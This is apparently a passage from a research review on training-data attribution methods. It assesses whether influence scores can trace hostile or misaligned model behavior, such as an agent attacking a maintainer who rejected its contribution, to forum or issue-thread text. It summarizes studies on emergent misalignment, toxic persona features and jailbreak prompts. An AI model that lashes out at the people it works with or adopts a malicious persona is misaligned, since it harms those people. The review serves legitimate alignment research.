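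Sometimes no single reply represents the behavior well. Quirke and colleagues describe an alternative that borrows from reinforcement learning. The model answers the same prompt $K$ times, a judge gives each answer $y_k$ a score $r_k$ for hostility, and the software uses

$$\nabla f = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} (r_k - \bar r)\, \nabla \log p(y_k \mid \text{scene}),$$

where $\bar r$ is the average score. If 5 of 20 answers are hostile and the judge scores them 1 and the rest 0, each hostile answer has a weight of +0.75 and each calm one −0.25. The query is then a contrast across everything the model tends to write, and it estimates how the rate of hostility itself responds to the weights. That makes it the closest match to $H(D)$. It gives no information about a scene where the model never turns hostile, though, because every weight is then zero.

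All these queries also require a choice of model. Grosse and colleagues took replies from a fine-tuned assistant but computed the scores with pretrained models, so their scores don't reflect anything that fine-tuning added or brought out. A hostile agent's reply can likewise be used as a query for its base model, if the base model gives that reply a reasonable probability.

### From documents to genres

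Document scores must be combined to provide evidence about a genre, and the right way to combine them depends on the question. The sum over all documents in the genre estimates the effect of removing it, subject to the problem in the four-number example. The average per token is more relevant to upsampling, because it estimates the effect of adding a fixed amount of such text. The two measures can rank genres differently. Suppose a million issue threads have an average score of 2, while 50 million blog posts of similar length have an average of 0.1. The threads have twenty times the influence per document, but the blog posts have the larger total, 5 million against 2 million.

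A group's summed influence can be computed without scoring each document separately. *TiKMiX* (2025) proposes Group Influence, which adds up the gradients of a whole domain and scores the total. With the same inverse Hessian, this gives the same result as adding the individual scores, so it saves computation but leaves the group error uncorrected. The combined score also doesn't show whether a few documents account for the result. This matters because Anthropic found that influence roughly follows a power law, with a small fraction of the data making up most of it.

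Adding up normalized scores such as TrackStar's gives a total with no clear meaning, so it is better to check which genres are overrepresented among the highest-scoring documents. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) does this with 5% of the training examples, comparing each domain's share of the top contributors with its share of all the data. If forum arguments were 3% of a corpus and 12% of its top-scoring documents, they would be four times as common there as chance predicts.

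Document length can distort either measure. Without normalization, long documents have large gradients because they contain more tokens. Normalization can overcorrect, since it increases the weight of a single mention in a very short text. In Sindlinger and colleagues' tests on facts, 22% of the top results were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." In the same way, a one-line insult could outrank a long, much more relevant grievance. Cutting every document into pieces of equal length before scoring would make the comparison fairer.

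Scoring a whole corpus takes more compute than most researchers have, so they score a sample. Sindlinger and colleagues drew 5 million sentences for their grammatical tests, keeping the same proportion of relevant ones as in the full corpus. This method would work badly for a rare genre. If issue threads are 1% of documents and 0.76% of them are toxic, a random sample of 5 million documents would contain only about 380 toxic threads. It is better to score a fixed number of documents from each genre, say 10,000, and estimate each genre's total score by multiplying its average by the number of documents it has in the corpus. A separate random sample from the whole corpus shows what an ordinary document scores.

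A random sample isn't a sufficient control, because hostile threads differ from ordinary web pages in subject and format as well as in tone. Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) provide a useful template in *Small edits, large models*. To test whether sections that animal advocates had added to Wikipedia influenced language models, they paired 36 of these sections with others from the same articles. They then used TrackStar with Llama 3.1 8B to rank all 72 for 80 questions about animal welfare. The advocates' sections took 68% of the top five places, against the 50% expected by chance. They took 52% for 90 unrelated questions about the same companies and other subjects, so they did not simply score well on everything.

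They also ran MAGIC on a smaller model fine-tuned on 118 advocacy texts and 118 random Wikipedia passages. They repeated the training with five random data orders. The ten most influential documents were all advocacy texts every time, although the ranking of individual documents varied. This supports conclusions about the group but not about any one document's rank.

However, much of this result could come from shared subject matter, since text about animal welfare helps a model predict questions about animal welfare. The study had no animal welfare text by other writers for comparison. A similar study of hostility could pair each hostile issue thread with a civil one from the same project that ends in the same kind of refusal, then score both using the contrast between hostile and civil replies. A control query could contrast two civil replies that differ only in a technical detail. If the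 hostile threads scored higher than the civil ones on the first contrast but not on the second, subject and format would be unlikely to explain the difference.

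## What attribution studies of harmful behavior have found

Most attribution studies of harmful behavior look for its sources in fine-tuning data, because these datasets are small enough for researchers to score every example and retrain without some of them. The main exception is research on toxic language, which traced the behavior to pretraining text and then pretrained the models again to check that result.

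### Toxic language in pretraining data

In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) began with the standard method. They pretrained Pythia-160M (160 million parameters) on a billion tokens from the web corpus OpenWebText. The model's own completions were rarely toxic, so they used toxic completions from a public benchmark as queries and averaged their gradients. They scored every training document with EK-FAC, removed the highest-scoring ones, and pretrained a new model on the rest.

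The new models were not much less toxic. Removing up to 10% of the data reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of it reduced toxicity by about a third, but made the model clearly worse at predicting ordinary text. A plain toxicity classifier worked better. When the researchers replaced the documents it flagged with clean text, the share of prompts that produced at least one toxic completion in 25 tries fell from 56% to 30%. (The same classifier graded the completions, which favors this method.)

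Document scores failed partly because many high-scoring documents were full of punctuation and common words, which make any completion more predictable. A single score for a long document can also miss one toxic sentence, or count everything around it as toxic. Coalson and colleagues therefore scored each token separately, using a contrast between toxic and harmless completions:

$$S_{ij} = -(\bar g_{\text{toxic}} - \bar g_{\text{safe}})^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(x_{ij}).$$

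Here $x_{ij}$ is token $j$ of document $i$, and each $\bar g$ is the average gradient over one set of completions. Taking the tokens with the highest scores still didn't work, so the researchers ranked documents by how many of their tokens scored in the top 1% and how high those scores were. They then worked down the list, selecting each top-scoring token and its immediate neighbors until they had 2% of the corpus.

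They also changed the training. If $T$ is the set of selected tokens, the new loss is

$$-\sum_{j \notin T} \log p(x_j) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{j \in T} \log p(x_j).$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the model learns to predict the rest of the text and to avoid the selected tokens. When pretrained this way, Pythia-1B produced a toxic completion for 6.5% of prompts, compared with 59% after normal training and 36% after filtering with the classifier. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 18.7 to 22.2 on ordinary web text.

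The result with $\lambda = 0$ is more informative for tracing, because the model still reads the selected tokens as context but isn't trained to produce them. This is fairly close to testing how it would behave if the tokens had been absent. In Pythia-410M, it lowered the share of prompts with a toxic completion from 57.5% to 26%, so ignoring 2% of the tokens prevented more than half of the toxicity. Setting $\lambda = 1$, which trains the model against those tokens, lowered the share to 9%. This is the best evidence so far that attribution can find pretraining text that contributes to a harmful behavior.

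The method is sensitive to its settings, though. The 9% rose to 43% when the researchers selected no neighboring tokens, and to 45% when they selected two on each side. Anyone studying hostility would probably need to search for settings that work for it. They might also need thousands of queries, since 1,000 gave clearly worse results than 10,000.

The selected tokens accounted for more than swearing. A second classifier, built to detect subtler toxicity such as stereotyping, flagged a completion for 23% of prompts with the new Pythia-1B and 56% with the original. But the completions were at most 20 tokens long, which is enough for an insult and hardly enough to name a wrongdoer, allege a motive and ask readers to take sides.

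### Some bad advice matters more

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) studied whether all harmful examples contribute equally to emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad behavior makes a model malicious more generally. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of wrong career advice created by Wang and colleagues, and scored each example by its influence on how misaligned the model's answers were. Then they removed a fifth of the examples and fine-tuned again, with 12 runs for each method of choosing which examples to remove.

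| Fifth of the examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| Random | About 45% |
| Most influential | About 40% |
| Least influential | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful, according to a classifier | No significant change |
| Least harmful, according to a classifier | About 47% |

The classifier, WildGuard, rated all the examples unsafe but with varying confidence, which the researchers used as a simple harmfulness rating. This rating was more useful in another test, in which they ranked the examples by harmfulness and by influence score, split each ranking into ten equal groups, and trained a separate model on each group. Both rankings predicted which groups would cause more misalignment, although the differences between groups were mostly larger with influence scores. Compared with a random tenth of the examples, the most influential tenth produced a misalignment rate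 about 20 percentage points higher, and the least influential tenth a rate about 20 points lower.

When half of the advice was good, WildGuard separated good from bad almost perfectly, and filtering by its rating changed the misalignment rate about as much as filtering by influence. A classifier may therefore be enough to separate hostile threads from civil ones. Influence scores should be more useful for finding which hostile threads affect behavior, because the classifier was poor at identifying which examples did so when all of them were bad.

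Paulo and colleagues could not explain why some examples were more influential than others. The influential examples tended to be more overconfident and more obviously wrong, but selecting data by such traits changed misalignment less than selecting it by influence. Some examples may better teach the task of giving bad career advice. A model trained on only the least influential fifth of the data gave such advice slightly less than 80% of the time, compared with about 95% for a model trained on all of it.

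The most influential examples also differed from model to model. For career and education advice, the scores from some pairs of models were negatively correlated, and OLMo's own scores were generally the best for filtering OLMo's data. Coalson and colleagues found that scores transferred much better between models for toxic language. When they selected tokens with one model and used them to train another, the share of prompts with toxic completions changed by at most 4.5 percentage points. Using Pythia-160M to select tokens also cut the time needed to score a billion tokens from 145 hours to 7.5. Perhaps the same words promote toxic completions in any model, while the effect of bad career advice depends on what a model learned earlier. Hostility after a rejection could resemble either case, so researchers should compute scores with the agent's own base model if they can.

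### Scoring influence on a trait

In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) give an example of an influence query going wrong. They asked a fine-tuned model how it would get revenge on someone, and it recommended a weapon while also mentioning identity checks, privacy and free speech law. They then grouped the training data by theme to see which themes had influenced the answer. The themes that ordinary influence functions ranked highest included legal terms and tax relief, which relate to the answer's incidental details, and food.

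Their alternative replaces the probability of the reply with the strength of a trait inside the model. While a model processes text, its activity at each layer is a list of numbers, and some directions in that space correspond to traits such as evil or sycophancy. If $v$ is the direction for evil and $a(x)$ is the activity on a test input $x$, the behavior becomes

$$f_v(\theta) = v \cdot a(x;\theta),$$

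and the rest of the influence formula stays the same. For the revenge answer, this raised themes such as slavery, conspiracy theories and criminality to the top.

To check the scores, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on four datasets: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and wrong answers to math problems. Half of each dataset was harmless. They removed the examples with the highest or lowest scores, fine-tuned again, and had a language model rate how evil the answers were. In Qwen2.5-7B, scores for the evil direction predicted the results better than ordinary influence scores on all four datasets. Training on only the most influential part of the insecure code data gave an evil score about ten times as high as training on all of it, which gave a score of about 1 out of 100.

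The advantage was less clear with real data. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on human-written assistant conversations raised its evil score from 0.5 to 2.3. Scores for the evil direction did better than ordinary influence scores when the researchers kept more than 10% of the data, but slightly worse, within the margin of error, when they kept very little. The researchers computed the ordinary scores from at most five of the model's worst replies and subtracted no civil replies, so the study doesn't show that a trait direction would do better than a large set of matched hostile and civil replies.

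*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) also measured influence on a model's internal features, in this case the effect of 200 fine-tuning examples on the features that predict refusal in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Many examples changed features they weren't supposed to affect, and retraining without the worst of these improved accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points over training on all 200. Dividing each influence score by the length of the gradient reversed the expected order of harmful and harmless examples. TrackStar uses this kind of normalization too, so a study of hostility should check whether its ranking of genres depends on it.

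### Harmful answers traced to a conspiracy guide

Pandey, Le and colleagues (2025), in *SocialHarmBench*, tested models on requests for help with propaganda, surveillance, war crimes and other political harms. To explain why harmful fine-tuning made models so willing to comply, they used EK-FAC to trace a tampered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's answers to 70 of these requests. An appendix describes the traced text as pretraining sequences, but the main text says it came from the harmful fine-tuning data. One of the passages begins "As a harmful assistant", which would be unusual on an ordinary web page.

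Pandey and colleagues print one traced answer for each of seven kinds of harm. A guide to starting a conspiracy movement repeatedly appears among the most influential documents, and it ranks first for the answers about denying history, producing fake research and running secret detention centers. An answer about rewriting news articles traces to instructions for making drugs.

Format could explain much of this. Both the answers and the most influential documents are numbered lists of steps, often with nearly the same opening sentence. Pandey and colleagues note that the documents were lists, but they did not subtract the scores for harmless answers in the same format, which could have shown whether the guide makes a model more harmful or just more likely to write lists. They also did not retrain the model without the guide. The study therefore identifies documents to test by retraining, but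 doesn't establish that any of them caused the harmful answers.

### Why 236 documents are easy to trace

The strongest agreement between attribution and retraining comes from the study of Wikipedia edits about animal welfare. Brazilek and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 236 documents in five different orders. In every order, advocates' edits filled the top ten places in the attribution ranking for animal welfare questions. For other questions about the same companies and people, they filled only four to six of the top ten places, about as many as expected by chance. When the researchers retrained without subsets of the documents, MAGIC predicted the order of the results perfectly in all ten runs.

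Several features of the experiment made these results much easier to get than they would be in pretraining:

- Half of the documents were about animal welfare, so the method only had to tell that subject from everything else.
- The model trained on four documents at a time, so it finished in 59 steps and each document had a noticeable effect. In the corpus that Chang and colleagues scored, a passage was one of 365 million.
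- So short a run made MAGIC affordable.
- Few other documents in the set could supply the same information, whereas a pretraining corpus may contain thousands of near-copies of a quarrel.

Brazilek and colleagues also measured a simple behavior, how well the model predicted text, rather than what it would say in a conversation. In a separate test, fine-tuning on the advocates' edits lowered perplexity on animal welfare text from 11.9 to 8.4. This shows that the model had learned the subject, but not that it had adopted the advocates' views. A model could likewise get better at predicting angry issue threads without becoming more hostile when it acts as an agent.

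The edits that most consistently ranked near the top described specific, dated events, such as a company's promise to stop selling eggs from caged hens. Brief statements of a politician's position ranked lower. If the same is true of grievances, a post that gives names, dates and a history of offenses may have more influence than a vague complaint.

### The text that activates a "toxic persona"

People often take OpenAI's research on persona features as evidence that villains in the pretraining data make models misaligned. Wang and colleagues use the name "toxic persona" for the GPT-4o feature that responds most to quotations from morally dubious characters. It also responds strongly to jailbreak prompts that try to give the assistant a different character. According to OpenAI's summary, misaligned reasoning models occasionally describe themselves in their reasoning as having a "bad boy persona".

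Vetter and colleagues studied four open models and found that strengthening a single feature could make an aligned model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They traced such features to stories about villains by searching a million web documents from an open pretraining corpus.

The text that activates a feature most strongly may not be the text the model learned it from. A spam filter trained on ordinary junk mail might give its highest score to a parody of spam that was not in its training data. Similarly, a model could learn to represent malice from crime reports, insults and courtroom testimony, and that feature might activate most strongly on a villain's speech because the speech is so purely malicious.

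Kowal and colleagues' mathematics shows how much is lost by ranking text by its activation. They start from the influence on a trait direction $v$ and simplify it in three steps:

$$-\nabla f_v^\top H^{-1}\nabla L \;\rightarrow\; -v\cdot\nabla_a L \;\rightarrow\; v\cdot(a_{\text{text}} - a_{\text{own}}) \;\rightarrow\; v\cdot a_{\text{text}}.$$

The first step ignores the curvature of the loss and how changing the weights for one input affects the model's activity on another. The second replaces the gradient with the difference between the model's activity on the training text, $a_{\text{text}}$, and its activity on what it would have written itself, $a_{\text{own}}$. The last step drops $a_{\text{own}}$, leaving only how strongly the text activates the direction. A document can therefore rank first even if the model already writes that way and has little left to learn from it.

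This shortcut took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,170 seconds for the full calculation. It often worked, and did well on the extreme opinions, where the harmful text looks malicious. But it sometimes failed completely to identify the harmful examples among the math problems. Wrong arithmetic doesn't look evil, but training on it can make a model's answers more evil. A list of the text that most activates a hostility feature could therefore miss text that causes hostile behavior without looking hostile.

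Misalignment may also involve losing a good character, which looking only for villainous characters in the training data would not explain. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the 1,000 features at the opposite end of the ranking from the toxic persona and found several that made misaligned models behave well again when strengthened. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), models that played eight toxic characters, including a vengeful prison guard, did not answer a questionnaire about moral values the way models fine-tuned on insecure code did. Testing eight characters can't rule out every persona, but the result supports the view that the assistant's usual character had broken down. If an agent turns hostile for that reason, the text that taught it to be patient could matter as much as any hostile text.

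### What follows for issue trackers and forums

None of these studies separates the influence of issue trackers or forums from that of other text.

| Study | Behavior | Data traced | Retraining check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalson and colleagues | Toxic completions | Pretraining | Yes, ignoring or penalizing the selected tokens |
| Paulo and colleagues | Misaligned answers | Fine-tuning | Yes, with 12 runs per filter |
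| Kowal and colleagues | Evil or sycophantic answers | Fine-tuning | Yes |
| Habibi and colleagues | Refusals | Fine-tuning | Yes |
| Pandey and colleagues | Help with political harms | Fine-tuning | No |
| Brazilek and colleagues | Predicting text about animal welfare | Fine-tuning | Yes, without subsets of documents |
| Wang and colleagues | Activity of a "toxic persona" feature | Pretraining | No |

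The toxicity study comes closest, because it changed pretraining and measured the result. But Coalson and colleagues did not report which genres their selected tokens came from, and those tokens made up 2% of the corpus. Toxic issue threads may make up only about one token in 13,000 by the earlier estimate, which is some 260 times less. They could still have a large influence when a maintainer rejects a contribution, since little other text describes that situation, but the existing results don't show whether they do.

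Labeling the documents by genre would not be enough to identify which ones cause the behavior either. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026), which concerns models for tabular data, points out that two training tasks with the same origin can have very different effects. The same was true of the bad career advice, which all came from one source and looked harmful, though some of it had a much larger effect than the rest.

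A researcher could adapt the toxicity experiment by using a corpus that includes labeled issue threads and forum posts, and replacing the toxic and harmless completions with hostile and civil replies to a rejected contribution. Counting the selected tokens by source would show whether issue threads supply more of them than their share of the corpus predicts. The researcher could then pretrain two models, excluding from the loss only the selected tokens in issue threads for the first, and the same number of tokens in civil threads from the same projects for the second. If the first model were less hostile after a rejection than the second, hostile issue threads would have contributed to the behavior. This comparison might underestimate their effect, because the first model would still have the hostile comments as context and learn from other people's replies to them.

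## How far attribution can be trusted at scale

In that experiment, researchers would use influence scores to choose which tokens to leave out of the loss. If the scores led them to choose the wrong tokens, they could conclude that a genre doesn't cause hostility when it does. To measure this risk, researchers need cases where they already know which text a model learned something from. Sindlinger and colleagues built several such cases in November 2026.

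### A test with a known answer

Sindlinger and colleagues start with a property that a model plausibly learns from particular sentences, such as the correct use of "himself". They filter out every sentence they can find with that property, then train one model on the full corpus and another on the filtered corpus. If only the first model learns the property, it presumably did so from the removed sentences. They then compute influence scores for the first model and count how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences have the property.

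Four of the properties are rules of grammar. A model gets a test pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. The models are versions of GPT-2, with 125 million parameters for up to 1.3 billion training tokens and 356 million for 5.6 billion. Removing the relevant sentences changed accuracy by these numbers of percentage points:

| Property | Example pair | 68M tokens | 130M | 1.3B | 5.6B |
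|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexives | "The boy hurt himself" / "herself" | +3.6 | −2.7 | −44.2 | −25.1 |
| Polarity items | "I'm not playing anymore" / "I'm playing anymore" | −16.0 | −15.0 | −27.0 | −32.0 |
| Quantifiers | "There are few cars" / "There are all cars" | −23.2 | −9.6 | −4.7 | −6.8 |
| Question order | "Which girls ran?" / "Which ran girls?" | −9.2 | −2.5 | −11.5 | −14.2 |

The removed text clearly mattered in most cases. Quantifiers are a partial exception, since the largest model still scored 91.3% without them. One likely reason is that the filter missed about a fifth of the relevant sentences in a hand-checked sample.

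The next table shows the share of top-ten sentences that had the property for the largest model. It covers only test pairs that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. K-FAC is EK-FAC without its final correction. The keyword search is BM25, a standard formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight.

| Property | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC | Keyword search |
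|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers | 77% | 78% | 86% | Below K-FAC |
| Polarity items | 35% | 45% | 51% | Below K-FAC |
| Question order | 37% | 15% | 50% | About equal to K-FAC |
| Reflexives | 12% | 20% | 30% | 100% |

K-FAC did best of the three influence methods on every rule. Keyword search did far better than any of them on reflexives, probably because the two sentences in a pair differ by a single word and any sentence containing "himself" counts as a hit. No single word marks a grievance, so tracing hostility is more like tracing the other three rules.

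Many of the apparent misses were reasonable. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive pronoun, but it could help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". Similarly, a model might learn part of how to hold a grudge from divorce memoirs. A researcher who expected only issue threads would count the memoirs as errors.

For most of the rules, the recovery rate changed little with the amount of training data. For reflexives, it was clearly higher in the models trained on less text. Yet at 68 million tokens, removing the reflexives from the training data didn't hurt the model. On 276 test pairs only the full model was right, and on 312 only the filtered model was. The scores were therefore best at finding reflexives when retraining gave no sign that the model had learned from them, so a list of influential documents that all look relevant is weak evidence of cause.

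### Facts and keyword search

The methods did worse on facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. Removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy from 18.8% to 15.1% in a model trained on public-domain and openly licensed text, and from 20.5% to 17.3% in one trained on Wikipedia. At best, 35% of the ten sentences the methods ranked highest supported the fact in the first model, and 26% in the second. For the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top results mentioned only one of the two names in the fact.

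A search of the whole corpus would probably do even worse. Sindlinger and colleagues scored 5 million ordinary sentences plus every sentence about the fact in question. By my calculation, that made the relevant sentences 30 to 40 times as common among the candidates as in the corpus.

Chang and colleagues searched a whole corpus for passages related to 5,415 facts. Keyword search put a passage stating the fact in its top ten 84.5% of the time, compared with 51.5% for the attribution method TrackStar. But when they trained the finished model for one more step on each retrieved passage, TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 2.11 percentage points, compared with 0.83 for keyword search. Passages that state a fact are apparently often not the ones that most affect whether the model produces it.

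This test favors TrackStar, though, because a training step moves the weights along a passage's gradient and TrackStar chooses passages by their gradients. The test also measures the effect of training a finished model on a passage again, whereas the claim about hostility concerns a model that was never trained on the text. Coalson and colleagues came closer to testing that claim when they removed high-scoring documents and pretrained again, and toxicity hardly fell.

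### Different methods name different culprits

In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods from four families, based on gradients, the model's internal activity, text embeddings (numerical summaries of meaning from a separate model) and shared words. They fine-tuned seven models with up to 8 billion parameters on five datasets, and had every method score the same 1,000 documents for each combination of model and dataset.

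Attribution methods from different families mostly disagreed. Rankings from gradients and from embeddings had almost no correlation. An easier test used one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy consistently passed 75% only when both methods came from the same family. Across families, it passed 65% only between methods based on shared words and methods based on embeddings.

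Even these figures may overstate the agreement, because the predictor fits a separate weight for each query, and a negative weight reverses a ranking. One method could therefore predict another's choices well even if it ranks last what the other ranks first. This may explain why plain gradient similarity predicted an influence function's choices well even though the two rankings had a negligible correlation overall.

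Disagreement between families of methods is partly expected, because keyword search measures resemblance and influence functions estimate an effect of training. But methods within the gradient family also disagree, which is harder to justify. Sindlinger and colleagues compared three ways of compressing the gradients for K-FAC on a small set of queries. Two of them ranked the relevant sentences almost identically, with correlations of at least 0.90. The third, which Grosse and colleagues introduced to score many queries in one pass, had correlations of only 0.20 to 0.75 with the other two.

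Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could try several methods and report the one that supports the desired claim. This risk exists even with few methods and little disagreement among them. If four unrelated methods each picked one of four genres at random, at least one would pick forum arguments 68% of the time. An honest researcher can introduce the same bias by trusting the method whose list looks most sensible, because a list looks sensible when it matches what people already believe about Reddit. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the method before seeing any results, or by publishing the results of every method they try.

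### Where the errors come from

The influence formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, but language models stop training before that point. Sindlinger and colleagues cite Bae and colleagues, who showed in 2022 that the usual fixes for this problem change what the formula estimates.

In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) prove that the formula doesn't need a single best setting of the weights. Under their assumptions, if training runs long enough with shrinking steps, a document's effect, traced through the whole run, approaches the influence function at whichever minimum the run reaches, except in directions where the loss is flat. In a small network that predicts the strength of concrete, the correlation between the traced effect and the influence function reached about 90%. But the proof requires the run to settle,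 so it doesn't cover a language model whose training stops early.

Attribution may also understate the influence of text that the model has learned thoroughly. Chang and colleagues found fewer supporting passages among the top results for the most common facts, those with at least 10,000 mentions, than for moderately common ones. They suggest that the model learned these facts early, so the passages produce only small gradients at the end of training. Another possible reason is that some of the "facts" were nonsense, such as the country in which "City" is located. Flame wars are also common, and a model that already predicts them well has little left to learn from another one. They could therefore get low scores even if the model would be much less hostile without them.

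**Chance.** Removing one document changes a model much less than a new random seed does. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that tests which remove a single document are therefore "not broken, just noisy". Suppose that the rate of hostility varies between runs with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 3 percentage points, and that removing a genre lowers it by $\delta = 2$ points. Detecting the difference 80% of the time takes

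$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} \approx 35$$

training runs with the genre and 35 without it. If the genre consists of a million threads with equal effects, detecting the effect of one thread would take 35 trillion runs of each kind. Nobody can check a claim about a single thread in this way.

Text can also change how much the runs vary without changing their average. In a small regression example from Mlodozeniec and colleagues, removing one data point hardly changed the average prediction but made the predictions far more variable. Similarly, five models might each be hostile 10% of the time without a genre, while with it four are never hostile and one is hostile half the time. The average is 10% in both cases, so a score for the average effect would not show the difference, though a developer who ships only one model would care about it.

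Besides the error from adding up scores across a group of documents, repeated text makes it hard to assign influence to any one document. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed exact repeats from their corpus, they lost more than half of the sentences, mostly because documents such as patents and government filings reuse so much wording. Issue threads also repeat text because people quote the comment they are answering, so an insult that three people quote appears four times.

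Genres can also combine to produce hostility, just as pretraining and post-training can. If a model learns from callout posts how to write an attack and from issue threads when a contributor feels wronged, attribution could credit each genre with all of the hostility.

### What scale adds

A method that works on a small collection can fail on a large one. Chang and colleagues scored TRAK, an older gradient method, on a scale where 1 means the first result is always right. It scored 0.401 with only 300 wrong candidates for each fact, but 0.001 when it had to search 19.6 million sentences.

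Most studies of large models search only part of the pretraining data. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) studied two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They used EK-FAC to score 5 million pretraining documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, for 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions per model. A document containing the answer ranked in the top 500 for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one.

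The larger model's questions were more obscure, such as when a particular library opened, so the drop doesn't show that attribution gets worse as models grow. Some of the failures also may not be scoring errors, because a page the model learned the answer from may not have been in the sample. A study of hostility would face the same uncertainty if it scored a random sample and found no influential issue threads.

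Scoring an entire pretraining corpus is possible in principle, but the computation required grows in proportion to the size of both the model and the corpus. At TrackStar's rate of 87 terabytes for 160 billion tokens, storing gradients for the 4.6 trillion tokens behind the OLMo models would take about 2.5 petabytes. Calculating those gradients for a model ten times as large as the one Chang and colleagues used would take nearly 290 times as much compute. Limited memory had already forced Chang and colleagues to compress the gradients more than they wanted to, and the 8-billion-parameter model's results were still improving as the stored gradients got larger.

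Post-training adds a problem that more computing power can't solve. Ruis and colleagues used the fine-tuned models to generate the answers and compute their gradients, but they computed the document gradients with the base models and ignored the fine-tuning data. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) argues that influence functions cannot separate the effects of pretraining data from those of fine-tuning data, because they use only the finished model.

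If an agent went through months of reinforcement learning after pretraining, a high attribution score for a forum thread could mean that the thread taught the base model to attack people, or that later training taught the attack and the thread only resembles it. Scoring the same hostile replies with both the base model and the finished agent would at least show whether the rank of forum threads depends on the later training.

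Outsiders also can't repeat this study, because Cohere's pretraining data is private. Ruis and colleagues released their questions and some of the documents they found, but nobody else can check the rest of the 5 million. A company that blamed Reddit for its agent's behavior would also be asking outsiders to trust an analysis they couldn't check, and more would be at stake.

### Is a disposition harder to trace than a fact?

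A tendency to lash out after a rejection is probably harder to trace than a fact like the year a library opened, because the fact may appear on only a few pages while the tendency could come from millions of threads. Each thread has a tiny effect, so its exact rank is mostly noise. Researchers also can't check whether a thread teaches resentment the way they can check whether a page states a fact. And removing the threads may not remove the tendency, because models can learn from indirect evidence. Sindlinger and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which models still learned a rare construction, as in "a beautiful five days", after researchers had removed every example of it.

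However, an influence spread across many documents is easier to sample. Ruis and colleagues found that when two questions required the same mathematical procedure, such as calculating a slope, a document's influence on one often predicted its influence on the other. This was mostly untrue for factual questions. The total influence of the sampled documents also varied less between reasoning questions than between factual ones, so the results depended less on which documents were in the sample. Attacking a maintainer seems more like a procedure than a fact, since the steps stay the same when the names change. If so, a moderate sample could be enough to detect the genre of text that influenced the attack.

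Averaging helps too. Suppose that each document's score has a random error of size $\sigma$, and that the errors of any two documents in the genre have a correlation of $\rho$. The error of the average over $n$ documents is then

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}.$$

The average score of 10,000 documents is 100 times as precise as a single score if the errors are independent. This fits the K-FAC comparison, where the compression method that ranked the sentences in a different order still found the right kind of sentence at most 6 percentage points less often than the best method.

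If the errors in documents' scores have a correlation of just 0.01, their average is at most 10 times as precise as a single score, however many documents the researcher adds. Documents in a genre share a format, a typical length and a vocabulary, and any of these can push all their scores in the same direction. A genre's total can therefore be very stable and still wrong. The best protection is to compare the genre with matched civil threads from the same projects, because they share most of those errors.

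Even a stable total needs careful reading, because one kind of text can include documents that make a behavior more likely and documents that make it less likely. Among the most influential documents for reasoning, Ruis and colleagues found ten times as much text from StackExchange as chance would predict. They found a similar pattern at the bottom of the ranking, among the documents that made the answers less likely. Forum arguments could likewise include both the threads that most encourage an attack and the threads that most discourage one, and reporting only the top of the ranking would leave out the second group.

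I think a genre is a more realistic target than a thread, and possibly an easier one than an obscure fact.

### A checklist for tracing claims

These questions are useful for judging a published claim that some kind of text made an agent hostile:

1. Did the researchers search the agent's own training data, and how much of it?
2. Did they compare hostile replies with civil replies to the same situation, or score the hostile ones alone?
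3. Did they score civil documents of the same format and subject, and report both ends of the ranking?
4. Did they choose the attribution method in advance, and does a simple keyword search give the same answer?
5. Does the genre still stand out with another random seed, another sample of documents and another way of compressing the gradients?
6. Did they score the finished agent or only its base model, and did they consider the post-training data?
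7. Did anyone retrain a model without the genre, and compare it with a model that lost the same amount of other text?

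## Retraining with more or less hostile forum text

Several groups have retrained models with more or less toxic text, which gives the strongest kind of evidence of that text's effects. The experiments below show how much toxic text can affect a small model, and how easily a poorly designed comparison gives the wrong answer. In these experiments, no retrained model was run as an agent whose contributions someone rejected.

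### What a sound comparison requires

Removing hostile threads from a corpus also shrinks it, and any text added to replace them can affect the results. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) reports experiments with small models and a small corpus in which 3.39% of the sentences were toxic or hateful. Deleting those sentences significantly reduced the models' bias and slightly hurt their performance. Deleting the same number of harmless sentences hurt performance about as much but reduced bias less, so the smaller corpus alone doesn't explain the reduction. The researchers also had Llama-3.3-70B rewrite the toxic sentences in milder language. This reduced bias surprisingly little, possibly because the rewrites introduced Llama's own style and biases. Polite rewrites of angry issue threads could cause the same problem, so real civil threads are a safer replacement.

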